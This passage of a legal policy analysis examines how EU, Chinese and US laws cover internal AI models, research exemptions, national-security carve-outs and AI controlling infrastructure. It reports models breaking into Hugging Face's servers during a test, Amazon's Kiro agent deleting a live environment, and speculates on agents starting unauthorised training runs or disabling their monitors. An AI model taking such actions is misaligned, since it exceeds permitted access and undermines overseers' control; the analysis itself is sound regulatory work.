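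This proposal is a sensible response to the July attack because it covers the testing itself, whether or not the system is offered to the public. But it would need a threshold, or every student who trains a small model would become a quasi-provider. Zhang advises Chinese AI companies to adopt such controls voluntarily, as a competitive advantage, but doesn't mention that China's Interim Measures exclude unreleased models more explicitly than the EU Act does.

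The Chinese exclusion may matter less in practice if companies publish their best models quickly. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* ran a September analysis headlined "China is open-sourcing its best AI models". A developer can't keep a long secret lead with a model that anyone can download soon after training. But the research agents would have done their work before their successor came out, and a developer that started to hold back its strongest models would have no duty under the Interim Measures to tell the CAC.

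China's leaders have sent mixed signals about how seriously they take these dangers. In July 2026, Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference about the risk of losing control of AI. Contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* identify this as his first known mention of the risk, but they doubt that the speech shows a concern with alignment as AI safety researchers understand it. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, an earlier report by a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The CAC's newer Framework treats self-improving AI as a more serious risk than that ranking suggests.

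Legislation could still close the gap. Legal scholars have drafted several model AI laws, which have no legal force. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* notes that one of these drafts widened ethics review and protected whistleblowers. Whistleblower protection would be especially useful for internal models, because employees may be the only people who know what a model has done.

In early November 2026, China's economic planning agency described plans for AI legislation and for safety standards covering the whole life of a system. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report, names DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba among the companies likely to be affected, but gives no timetable. If the standards are voluntary, they will add little to the Framework. A binding law could do more if it doesn't copy the exclusion in Article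 2.

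## Exemptions for research and for national security

An AI law can exempt a system that meets its main test. For systems that never face the public, the most important exemptions are those for research and for national security, and the EU AI Act has both.

### The EU's two research exemptions

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system or model until the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. A company can train a model, find that it doesn't work and start again without any duties under the Act. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act regulates through special rules on matters such as official approval and participants' consent.

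Article 2(6) concerns finished systems. It exempts systems and models "specifically developed and put into service" purely for scientific research, along with their output. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) gives the example of a university that builds a program to analyse cancer images in its laboratory and never uses it to diagnose patients.

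When the research agents develop a successor model, the successor is the subject of the research and the agents are the tools. Article 2(8) exempts the work on the successor. As Pistillo points out, it doesn't exempt the use of a working AI system to produce research, so only Article 2(6) could exempt the agents.

### Whether AI-run research counts as scientific

Pistillo argues that Article 2(6) of the AI Act does not exempt commercial AI-run research. The words "specifically" and "sole" imply that a developer must build the system for science and use it for nothing else, which rules out a general-purpose model that also drafts memos. The research must also be scientific, and Recital 25 deals separately with "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until the resulting system goes on the market or into service. Under the same recital, the Act still applies to any other AI system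 that people might use for research. Kwon and Casper likewise conclude that using AI to speed up the development of commercial models shouldn't qualify for the exemption.

The Act defines neither "scientific" nor "product-oriented", so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. REACH treats research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. It has a separate category for research on products and processes, which includes scaling up production in a pilot plant. Pistillo takes two factors from REACH, the scale of the research and its purpose. By these standards, training a "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately cause to misbehave so that they can study the failure, is scientific research, while developing a better way to use the company's chips is product development.

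The reference to processes matters for companies that don't plan to sell the successor. A model that a company will use to build further models is part of its production process, so improving that process would count as product-oriented research under the REACH approach, even if the company said that its agents weren't working on a product.

The opposite view is also defensible, and Pistillo provides many of the arguments for it. The EU's data protection regulation interprets scientific research broadly, to include applied and privately funded work. Research can also be scientific when it is done on a large scale, since about 3,000 people signed the paper announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. Wernick and Meding (2025) report in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* that some commentators would allow the exemption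 for corporate units such as Google Health in certain circumstances. Because Article 2(6) applies to AI systems *or* models, a company could also build a dedicated research system around a general-purpose model and claim the exemption for the system alone. Finally, if the agents discovered a new way for machines to learn, that would be a scientific result even if the company later used it in a product.

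These arguments show that a private company can do exempt research, possibly on a very large scale. They are less convincing on whether research is the *sole* purpose. If the company runs the agents to build a model that it intends to sell, it has a commercial purpose, even if it also hopes to learn from them. The comparison with data protection law is also imperfect, because that law relaxes only some of its rules for research and requires safeguards in return. Article 2(6) exempts research from the whole Act, so a court has more reason to read it narrowly. Pistillo's interpretation therefore seems better for commercial agents, though no court has confirmed it.

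The European Union left both exemptions unchanged when it amended the Act in July 2026. The European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* promised to prioritize guidance on them, particularly for research on medicines and medical devices. Guidance with that focus might help hospitals more than AI companies.

### A model that runs only in a safety evaluation

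Suppose a developer finishes training a model and runs it only to test whether it can attack computer systems, and no staff can use it for ordinary work. Article 2(8) should exempt this, because putting a system into service means using it for its intended purpose, and testing is not that purpose. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) support a generous reading, since they allow companies to experiment during development even with manipulative techniques that the Act might prohibit in a consumer product.

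Whether the exemption applies is less clear when a test affects the outside world. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system *for its intended purpose* outside a laboratory or simulated environment. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI had not planned to test them on another company's servers. It could argue that this was a laboratory test that went wrong, and that Article 2(8) still applied to any model not yet on the market or in service. If that is right, a developer keeps the exemption even when its containment fails, although containment is one of the main reasons for treating laboratory research leniently.

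Meszaros and colleagues discuss a similar problem in medicine. A device in a hospital room records conversations between doctors and patients and sends them to a laboratory, where an AI system makes predictions that the doctors never see. Meszaros and colleagues think this could count as real-world testing if the system's purpose is diagnosis, but probably not if the developers are only checking the equipment. By the same reasoning, a developer that gives a model live internet access to test how well it works online may be testing it in real-world conditions.

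Even without the research exemption, the developer might have few duties. The Act's special rules for real-world testing mainly concern high-risk systems, and a general-purpose model under evaluation is often not one.

The evaluation clearly ends, and use begins, when employees rely on the model's work for something other than learning about the model. An engineer who asks the model to repair the testing software, for example, is using it to do a job for the company.

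### Agents that produce a commercial successor

The research agents are already doing such a job. Their developer finished the model and set a thousand copies of it to work, so on Pistillo's reading neither exemption covers them. Article 2(8) still covers the successor until someone outside the company receives it or the staff start using it. The company is therefore using a model that isn't exempt to do exempt research on another model, possibly on the same computers.

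Recital 25 suggests that a company cannot rely on Article 2(8) indefinitely by retraining its agents on the results of their own experiments. The recital preserves the duty to comply once a system goes into service as a result of research, even though the developer may keep working on it. If retraining meant that an agent was never finished, Article 2(8) would be almost unlimited, because a developer could avoid putting any system into service by continuing to improve it.

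The company needs an exemption only if the Act applies to the agents, which is doubtful if they run only in California and nobody in Europe uses them.

### A university that publishes its results

The research exemption wouldn't cover the same agents even if a university licensed them solely to study how neural networks learn and published everything it found. Meszaros and colleagues consider a university that buys a company's lung-cancer system solely for research, and they conclude that the exemption doesn't apply because the company didn't develop the system solely for research. The agents weren't developed solely for research either.

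The company that licensed the model would have most of the duties, and the university, as a deployer, would have few unless its use was high-risk. If the university built its own research system around the model, it could also argue that Article 2(6) exempts that system separately.

The university's position is harder if the agents train a new model and the university wants to share it. Wernick and Meding argue that Article 2(6) covers putting a model into service but not placing it on the market. Researchers routinely upload their models to sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, and under the Act even a free download can count as supply to the market. If it does, the research exemption stops applying when the model is uploaded, even though many scientists would consider sharing the model part of the research.

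One objection is that a university isn't engaged in commercial activity. Wernick and Meding reply that EU product law interprets "commercial activity" broadly and can include non-profit bodies, though not occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists. The objection seems fairly strong for a doctoral student who uploads one model, and weaker for a laboratory that regularly releases models with corporate partners. Either way, publishing a model can create duties for a university that a company avoids by keeping its model secret.

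### Research carve-outs in other instruments

The Council of Europe's convention does not apply to research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The testing exception fits an incident like July's better than the EU's rule on real-world testing does, because it depends on what the test could do to people and not on the system's intended purpose. The exemption might not cover the research agents, since the company has already made them available to its own staff.

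M-24-10, a US federal memo from 2024, didn't cover agencies' use of AI for basic or applied research unless the research aimed to develop a particular AI application for the agency. It would therefore have covered the agents if a government laboratory had used them to build its own next model. The current memo, M-25-21, also lets agencies run small, temporary pilot projects without all of its usual safeguards. Neither memo binds private AI companies, so these exceptions don't matter to them. China's Interim Measures exclude research that doesn't serve the domestic public.

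### Why lawmakers treated research as the safe stage

Kwon and Casper trace these exemptions to product regulation, in which a company develops a product before supplying it, and the danger comes from customers' use. A prototype lift in a factory can injure the engineers, but it can't harm the public. The European Commission also regards early experiments as a way to make a product safer before customers get it.

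This reasoning depends on the experiment staying in the laboratory. Software connected to a network may not stay there, as Hugging Face discovered. Safety evaluations can be especially risky because testers may lower the model's safeguards, as OpenAI did.

AI-run research creates a different problem, because the research is a use of AI. The agents' mistakes can affect the next model before anybody outside the company knows it exists. Kwon and Casper also observe that an internal model can pass gradually from experiments to everyday work without any event that anyone would call deployment. An engineer might try a model on one task in March and depend on it for most tasks by June. A law that exempts everything before first use relies on a date that the company may be unable to identify.

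### Reasons to keep a research exemption

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research, and Recital 25 of the AI Act commits the law to respecting freedom of science. If researchers needed a regulator's approval to train a model, the government would have some control over which questions they could ask. This matters even if the regulator is well-meaning, because some useful research will embarrass governments or large companies.

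Safety research needs particular protection. A team that studies deception may have to train a deceptive model, and a rule against dangerous models could stop that work while doing little to reduce the danger. Wernick and Meding warn that even in-house research on practices the Act prohibits could create liability. The Commission's guidelines, however, permit scientific research on people's responses to subliminal or deceptive AI. The Commission's position is more convincing, because Article 2(6) exempts qualifying research from the whole Act, including its prohibitions.

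Paperwork is also a burden. For a high-risk system, Wernick and Meding list risk management throughout the system's life, data governance, technical documentation and security measures. Academic researchers often lack the time, money and expertise for this. At the start of a project, they may also have little idea what the model will be able to do, so they would be assessing risks they can't yet describe. Many experiments fail, and the documents would then describe a model nobody uses. Meszaros and colleagues add that strict rules could push research into countries with weaker ones.

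These are good reasons to exempt students, small laboratories and contained safety experiments. They are much weaker for a company with $2 billion in revenue that runs a thousand agents to build its next product. The company already knows a good deal about the agents, because it has finished training them. Even Wernick and Meding, who want more freedom for researchers to publish, accept that the exemptions shouldn't be generous enough to dilute companies' obligations.

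### National security and defence in Europe

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes systems supplied or used *exclusively* for military, defence or national-security purposes. The European Commission explains that the exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not on who runs it. It can therefore cover a private contractor, but not a defence ministry that uses AI for an ordinary civilian purpose. The Act generally covers police work, even when it concerns threats to public security.

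If a system has both a military and a civilian purpose, the Act covers it. The Commission gives the example of a company that offers a remote biometric identification system for both law enforcement and national security. The company must comply with the Act, but the Act does not apply to an intelligence agency's use of the system for its own purposes. The Act also covers a military system if someone later uses it for civilian work, even temporarily.

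The word "exclusively" prevents most AI companies from using this exclusion for their internal models. Article 2(3) would exclude the research agents if they worked only on a defence ministry's projects, even in a private laboratory in Dublin, but not if they also helped to build a commercial chatbot. A power company couldn't exclude the grid controller by arguing that blackouts threaten national security, because supplying homes with electricity is a civilian purpose.

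The EU has no equivalent AI rules for the systems that Article 2(3) excludes. It leaves national security to the member states and military AI largely to national and international law. The Council of Europe's convention similarly leaves out national defence and lets states exclude activities that protect their national-security interests, though those activities must still respect international human rights law.

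### The American rules for national-security systems

Both federal memos exclude AI that is part of a "national security system". Under federal law, these include systems used for intelligence work, military command and weapons, and systems that handle certain classified information. Routine administrative systems, such as those for payroll and personnel, don't count as military or intelligence systems merely because a military agency runs them. M-25-21 would therefore probably still cover an AI tool that screens applicants for civilian jobs at the Pentagon.

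The American exclusion has no clear equivalent of the EU's word "exclusively". *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2024), from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), responds to public comments on M-24-10. Some commenters feared that an agency could exempt an immigration or law-enforcement system by giving it a trivial security function. Others asked for explicit coverage of systems with both security and civilian uses. OMB declined to change the exclusion, replying that the law limits which systems agencies can classify as national-security systems, and that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required it to leave those systems to a separate memorandum.

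Biden signed that National Security Memorandum in October 2024. An accompanying framework prohibited some uses of AI, including any that would remove human control over a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It also required agencies to test high-impact systems and assess their risks. Pistillo notes that the memorandum also directed the Commerce Department to test models for several capabilities, including the ability to automate the development of other models.

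It is unclear how much of this still applies in late 2026. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, but that did not automatically cancel the memorandum, which was a separate presidential document. If the memorandum no longer applies, M-25-21 does not replace it, because M-25-21 has the same exclusion for national-security systems.

Some older rules don't depend on Biden's order. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and national-security systems must meet strict cybersecurity requirements. But the directive would not ordinarily apply to a thousand research agents in a defence laboratory. The cybersecurity requirements would protect the agents' network, but would not necessarily require anyone to test what the agents could do.

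## AI that controls infrastructure

AI systems already send commands to data centres and power equipment, with very different amounts of human approval. In August 2018, Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind described a system that ran the cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors and chose new settings, which the local control system checked against safety limits and carried out. Staff didn't approve each change, but they could take back control at any time.

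Hangzhou's power company has built an "AI dispatcher" called Guangqing, *Zhejiang Daily* reported in August 2026. Guangqing advises human dispatchers but doesn't control the grid itself. When a substation is close to overloading, a dispatcher types in the problem and Guangqing drafts a plan for rerouting the power. The dispatchers then issue the commands, at least half an hour sooner than if they had worked out the plan by hand. A platform in Sichuan may have more control. Since July 2026, it has handled forecasting, dispatch, monitoring and market trading for a 10-gigawatt group of hydropower, wind and solar plants, according to Xinhua's *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026). The article doesn't mention whether people approve each dispatch.

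The most disputed case happened in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud platform, when engineers let the company's AI coding tool, Kiro, change a live system. According to accounts given to the Financial Times and summarised by Gizmodo, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Two people normally have to approve Kiro's changes, but this time it had the permissions of an engineer with unusually broad access, so it needed no approval. The outage lasted 13 hours, The Decoder reports, but affected only a tool customers use to track their spending, in one region of mainland China.

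Amazon blames access permissions that someone had set wrongly, and says the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Amazon is probably right that an engineer with those permissions could have caused the same outage, but that is also a reason to pay attention to an agent's permissions.

It is hard to tell how common such incidents are. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal Amazon document about later outages first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI didn't cause it.

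### Safety components in the EU AI Act

The claim that AI laws leave a gap is weakest for infrastructure. Under point 2 of Annex III of the EU AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if its provider intends it to be a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. This applies even if the system makes no decisions about people, and the Act's rules on putting systems into service mean it can also apply to a system the operator built for its own use.

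The European Union rewrote the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, calls these the purpose-based and consequence-based routes. A program that detects gas leaks qualifies through its purpose, while one that sets the pressure in a gas main might qualify through the consequences of a failure, even if its maker intended it only to save energy.

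The same amendments exclude systems used solely for the non-safety aspects of purposes such as automation, convenience and performance optimisation, unless a system's failure would endanger health and safety.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) define high-risk infrastructure AI more narrowly. Under the draft, a system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure to qualify. Tools that only optimise performance or are used solely for cybersecurity don't qualify. The classification also depends on whether an independent backup could prevent the harm.

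Some of the draft's classifications are odd. It treats cameras that guard the perimeter of a power facility as high-risk, along with a system that watches traffic and adjusts the traffic lights, but not a system that forecasts imbalances on the grid, even though it accepts that the forecasting system's mistakes could affect the grid's stability. It also puts two very similar tools in different classes, so a vendor would have trouble predicting which example its own product resembled. Both tools look for anomalies in data from a working electricity grid to help people make decisions. The draft counts one as high-risk because it supports "critical functions" such as load distribution, but excludes the other because a human operator checks the anomalies. Elsewhere the draft says that human involvement has no effect on whether a system's purpose falls under Annex III.

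Even a clear safety component is high-risk only if the organisation using it is a "critical entity", a status that each member state assigns under a separate EU directive on the resilience of essential services. The law firm McCann FitzGerald calls these cumulative conditions a "narrow gateway" in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. The draft also excludes AI safety components in nuclear energy production, because the EU has separate nuclear law.

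If a system meets all the conditions, its provider must manage its risks, test its accuracy and robustness, keep it secure and design it so that people can oversee it. The operator must assign trained staff to that oversight and keep the system's logs. Two of the Act's other usual duties either do not apply to these systems or apply differently.

The first is the fundamental-rights impact assessment, which Article 27 requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to carry out before they use most of the high-risk systems on the list. They have to describe which groups of people the system is likely to affect and how it could harm them. The article explicitly exempts critical infrastructure. This is partly reasonable, since a blackout affects everyone in the area and the assessment is better suited to a system that ranks benefit claimants. However, a controller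 that has to cut off some districts to save the rest of the grid does choose between groups of people, and Article 27 doesn't require the operator to assess those choices.

Infrastructure systems are also registered differently. Under Article 49, providers must enter most high-risk systems on the list in an EU database, much of which is public, but register infrastructure systems at national level. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a public list of the software that runs each country's power grid would be useful to an attacker. But police and border systems go into a restricted section of the EU database, which the Commission can read. Because infrastructure systems are left out of the database, researchers and journalists can't use it to find out how much infrastructure is controlled by AI.

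### The grid controller under the Act

The grid controller's operator could argue that the controller isn't a safety component because balancing supply and demand is optimisation. The operator could add that the safety components are the network's independent protective relays, which automatically disconnect a line when they detect a fault.

This argument has some support in the Commission's draft but is weak under the amended Act. Relays protect lines and transformers from damage by switching them off, which can spread a blackout. A long blackout can kill people who depend on medical equipment or heating. If a controller's failure could cause such a blackout, the controller should qualify as high-risk under the amended Act because of those consequences, and the Act outranks the Commission's guidelines. The draft's traffic-light example also suggests that a system that acts on infrastructure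 is easier to classify as high-risk than one that only informs staff.

An operator that built its own controller has the duties of both provider and deployer, but if it bought the controller, the vendor has the provider's duties. The vendor may not know whether its customer is a critical entity, because that status can be confidential. According to the draft, vendors can build to the high-risk standard anyway, and operators can demand this in their contracts without revealing why.

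The Act's high-risk duties, which begin on 2 December 2027, also won't apply to every controller already in use by then. Under the amended Article 111, a system put into service before that date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private grid operator that installs its controller in November 2027 could run it for years without having to meet these duties. This gives operators a reason to install systems early and avoid redesigning them, even if a redesign would make them safer.

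### Laws that apply to the operator

Several older laws cover the same controller because of who runs it or what it is connected to. They apply equally whether the operator wrote or bought the software.

The EU's NIS2 directive is a 2022 cybersecurity law that member states implement through national laws. It covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, water, transport, health and cloud computing. These organisations must manage the risks to their computer systems, including by controlling access, checking suppliers and planning for outages, and their senior managers must approve the measures. After a significant incident, they must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72. The directive mentions AI only in its preamble, as a tool for defending against attacks. But its duties extend to system failures and human error, so an operator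 that uses AI to control its infrastructure has to consider that the AI might malfunction.

China's *Regulations on the Security Protection of Critical Information Infrastructure*, in force since September 2021, don't mention AI either. They cover important networks and systems in energy, water, transport, finance, telecoms and other sectors if a failure could seriously endanger national security, the economy or the public interest. The authorities for each sector decide which systems qualify and tell the operators. An operator must then set up a security team, vet its key staff, test its systems at least once a year and report major incidents. Unlike China's rules on generative AI, these regulations aren't limited to services for the public, so they can cover a dispatch system that only the grid company's engineers see.

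In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid, subject to approval by the federal energy regulator. Its cybersecurity standards start from equipment that could harm the reliable operation of the grid within 15 minutes if it were unavailable, degraded or misused. The test is a system's possible effect on the grid, so the operator doesn't need to decide whether the software is AI or what its designers intended. Utilities must control access to these systems and, for the more important ones, authorise and document software changes.

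Another NERC standard requires utilities to staff their real-time control rooms with certified operators, so a utility can't leave the grid controller unattended. The operators don't have to approve every command. That would be impractical, because conventional software has adjusted the output of power stations every few seconds for decades.

Of these operator laws, only Montana's has a duty written specifically for AI. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) mainly limits regulation, allowing state and local governments to restrict the private use of computing only where necessary for a compelling interest. But where a critical facility is "controlled in whole or in part by a critical artificial intelligence system", the organisation using the system must develop a reasonable risk management policy that takes recognised standards into account. The state's list of critical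 facilities includes electrical control centres, transmission lines, water treatment plants and telephone switching offices.

The duty is very light. The operator develops the policy after deploying the system, doesn't have to send it to anyone, and faces no specific penalty for failing to write one. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts. The original bill would have required operators to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, but legislators removed that requirement.

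That requirement would have been close to what some engineers recommend. In July 2026, *China Science Daily* reported on a plan by Zhu Jizhong's team at South China University of Technology to bring language-model agents into grid control rooms. The agents would start with tasks such as forecasting and accident analysis and gain authority in stages. They could choose only from a set of safe actions, and people would supervise them continuously and could take over.

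Under Montana's act, an AI system is "critical" only if it makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, but the act doesn't define "consequential decision". Colorado's law uses the same term for decisions about matters such as a person's job, housing or loan. If a Montana court adopted that meaning, the grid controller would fall outside a law written for power stations and dams. The court would probably avoid this reading, because the infrastructure duty would then cover almost nothing. Still, the drafting shows how easily a rights-impact test can end up in a law with a different purpose.

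| Law | Does it mention AI? | Main duties | Does it cover the grid controller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex III point 2 | Yes | Risk management, testing, logs and human oversight | Probably, if the operator is a critical entity and the system isn't exempt as an older one |
| NIS2 | Only in the preamble | Manage security risks and report significant incidents | Yes, if the operator is large enough |
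| China's infrastructure regulations | No | Security team, yearly tests and incident reports | Yes, if the authorities designate the system |
| NERC standards | Not as a condition of coverage | Access controls, records of changes and certified staff | Yes, on the high-voltage grid |
| Montana's act | Yes | Write a risk policy after deployment | Probably |

A federal agency that ran the controller would also have to treat it as high-impact under the White House memo M-25-21. The law therefore seems to cover AI on the power grid, but most of these laws deal with security and reliability in general. NIS2 and the Chinese regulations require an operator to protect the controller from intruders, but they don't require it to test how a trained model behaves in a storm unlike any in its training data. The AI Act's robustness duties come closest to requiring such tests, but they don't apply yet.

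### An agent with administrator rights

A general-purpose agent on a cloud platform is much harder to classify. Suppose a cloud company gives such an agent administrator rights so that it can fix faults, and the agent can delete databases, change permissions and shut down servers. Its developer sold it as a coding assistant, and no one has described it as a safety component.

The AI Act's category of critical digital infrastructure includes cloud platforms and data centres. The Commission's draft gives a fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing centre as its example of a high-risk system, but excludes tools that improve a platform's service and operations from the category. Under this approach, an agent used for those purposes would not be high-risk even if it could erase a hospital's records.

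The law could cover the agent in three ways, but none is reliable. First, the amended Act makes the agent a safety component if its failure would endanger people's health, whatever its maker intended. A cloud outage can endanger patients, but the harm also depends on the hospital and its backups, and the Commission's draft calls for a direct link. The draft also requires the provider to intend the system for a listed use. The rewritten definition arguably overrides this requirement for safety components, but that is not yet certain.

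The second is the draft guidance's presumption that multi-purpose systems are high-risk, but a careful developer can avoid it by excluding high-risk uses in its documents.

The third depends on the customer. Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. Once the high-risk rules apply, the original developer will have to help by supplying documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that the system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. But the cloud company may not have changed the agent's purpose. Kiro was still a coding tool during the outage at Amazon. Its access rights were different, but the Act's classification largely ignores access rights.

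NIS2 does better here. A 2024 EU regulation that details its requirements for cloud providers has rules on administrator accounts and changes to live systems, and it treats a complete outage of more than 30 minutes as a significant incident. These rules deal directly with the kind of mistake Amazon described, but they assume that a person is behind each account. If an agent uses an engineer's permissions, the records may show only that the engineer made the change, and a reviewer might not realise that no person chose it.

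The American rules cover less. NERC's standards are for the power grid, so they would apply only if a utility ran its control systems on the platform. Montana's list of critical facilities includes broadband equipment but not data centres or cloud platforms. Even at a listed facility, the agent's operator could claim the state's exclusion for tools that communicate in natural language and generate content under an acceptable-use policy. The legislature probably had chatbots in mind, but many agents also take instructions in plain English, and a command to delete a server is arguably generated content.

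### A lab's own computing cluster

Suppose the developer of the research agents also lets them run the company's own computing cluster. The agents decide which experiments get which machines, restart servers and adjust the cooling. They would then control infrastructure as well as do AI research.

The EU's infrastructure rules would mostly not cover AI agents that a company uses in its own computing cluster. NIS2 covers companies that provide data-centre services, but its preamble excludes data centres that a company owns and runs for its own purposes. Such a cluster provides no essential service to anyone else, so a member state would have little basis for naming its owner a critical entity, and the infrastructure entry in Annex III of the AI Act would not apply. If the company also served customers from the cluster, it might count as a cloud provider under NIS2. If it rented the cluster,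 the cluster's owner would have to secure the platform, but the company would still decide what its agents did with the rented machines.

China's regulations are more flexible, because the authorities can designate an important system in any sector if its failure could seriously endanger national security. The authorities could plausibly designate a leading AI company's cluster even if it didn't serve the public. The company would then have to secure and test its network every year, although the regulations wouldn't specify how much authority to give the agents.

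Large private clusters can affect the grid that supplies them, so infrastructure law has a reason to cover them even though an ordinary breakdown mostly harms only the company, which loses some experiments. In July 2024, after a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia, data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts disconnected almost simultaneously, and grid operators had to deal with the surplus. An agent that suddenly shut down a very large cluster could cause a similar disturbance. NERC's standards have mainly applied to companies that generate, transmit and balance electricity, not to their customers.

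The more serious danger is that agents controlling the cluster could start an unauthorised training run or switch off the software that monitors them. No equipment would fail and nobody would be hurt at the time, so the concept of a safety component would help little even if the EU extended it to private clusters.

### Small operators and older systems

Size limits leave out another group of systems. NIS2 generally exempts organisations with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover, although member states must include some small essential service providers. Software lets a small company control a lot of equipment, so the exemption makes less sense for such a company than for a village water company. A start-up with 40 employees that managed 100,000 home batteries of 5 kilowatts each would control up to 500 megawatts, as much as a fair-sized power station.

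China already has this kind of business on a large scale. A "virtual power plant" coordinates many small devices to act together like a power station. Xinhua reports that electric cars at one charging station in Chengdu can feed power back to the grid for payment at peak times, and that AI will schedule them within limits set by the owners once the chargers are connected to a virtual power plant. At the end of June 2026, China's virtual power plants could adjust about 20.4 gigawatts.

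Under the Commission's draft, combining small power sources in this way is an essential service, but the AI is high-risk only if a member state has named the company a critical entity. In the United States, home batteries and car chargers connect to local distribution networks, which federal reliability law leaves to the states. An AI system that managed only these devices could therefore fall outside NERC's standards, even if a mistake affecting all of them at once would disturb the high-voltage grid.

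Regulators could fix this without a new kind of AI law. They could base the size limit on how much electric power a company controls instead of how many people it employs. National authorities in the EU could also already name a large virtual power plant as a critical entity. Covering private clusters and agents with administrator rights would take a bigger change, because their owners may never provide an essential service or intend the AI to have a safety function.

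## US laws that name internal use

California, New York and Illinois have laws for the companies that train the largest AI models. These laws cover a company based on the computing power it uses for training and impose heavier duties based on its revenue, whether or not its models are used in essential services or in decisions about individuals. Those heavier duties concern catastrophic risk, so they can apply to a model that no customer has ever used.

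California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. New York has since rewritten its own law along the same lines, and Illinois has copied most of the design, so California's definitions now matter well outside the state. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the full text in its entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Several of the act's effects on internal models depend on one or two words in that text.

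### Which companies SB 53 covers

The Act defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model must learn from a broad data set, produce general output and be adaptable to many tasks. This definition excludes specialised software such as the grid controller, however large it is.

A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. Coverage can therefore begin on the first day of a large training run, months before the company has anything to release.

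The company must also have used, or intend to use, that much computing power itself. Suppose a trading firm downloads a published model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, fine-tunes it using little computing power and runs it as a team of research agents. The firm isn't a frontier developer, because it did only a tiny part of the training. The original developer has to assess risks from its own internal use of the model but not from the trading firm's. On this reading, SB 53 doesn't require anyone to assess what the firm's agents might do.

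Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers have to publish a short report when they release a model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Act's civil penalty applies only to large developers, which weakens the duties on smaller ones.

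The revenue test is meant to spare small companies, but it can also exempt large ones that keep their models in-house. A start-up could raise $5 billion from investors, spend it on a frontier model and a thousand research agents, and have no revenue because it sells nothing. It would have none of the Act's duties on internal use. A rich parent company can't avoid those duties through a subsidiary, because affiliates' revenue counts, but an independent laboratory could avoid them for years. The revenue test therefore brings back part of the supply test that the rest of the Act avoids.

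### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The duties of large developers mostly concern "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of the following:

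- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The words "storage" and "use" matter because they cover risks that can arise without a release or a decision about a particular person. A model that was only in storage could create a catastrophic risk if it were stolen, and a team of agents could create one while the company was using them for research.

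The definition is narrower in other ways. If a company put a frontier model in charge of a power grid and the model accidentally caused a deadly blackout, the harm would probably fall outside all three descriptions, because the model would not have helped with a weapon, attacked anyone or escaped control. The definition also excludes the faster research and concentration of power that internal models might bring, unless they lead to a single incident of the listed kinds. The Act covers the most dramatic dangers of internal AI, which is a reasonable place to start, but not the slower ones.

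### Release and internal use

Stix and colleagues found that in most AI laws, "deploy" could mean more than release. SB 53 defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to an outsider mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count, so lending a model to a testing organisation would not be deployment. Anthropic's arrangement with selected partners in Project Glasswing would count if the model was above the threshold, because the partners used it to secure their own software.

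A large developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. It is not required for a model that stays in-house, but the Act has separate duties that explicitly mention internal models.

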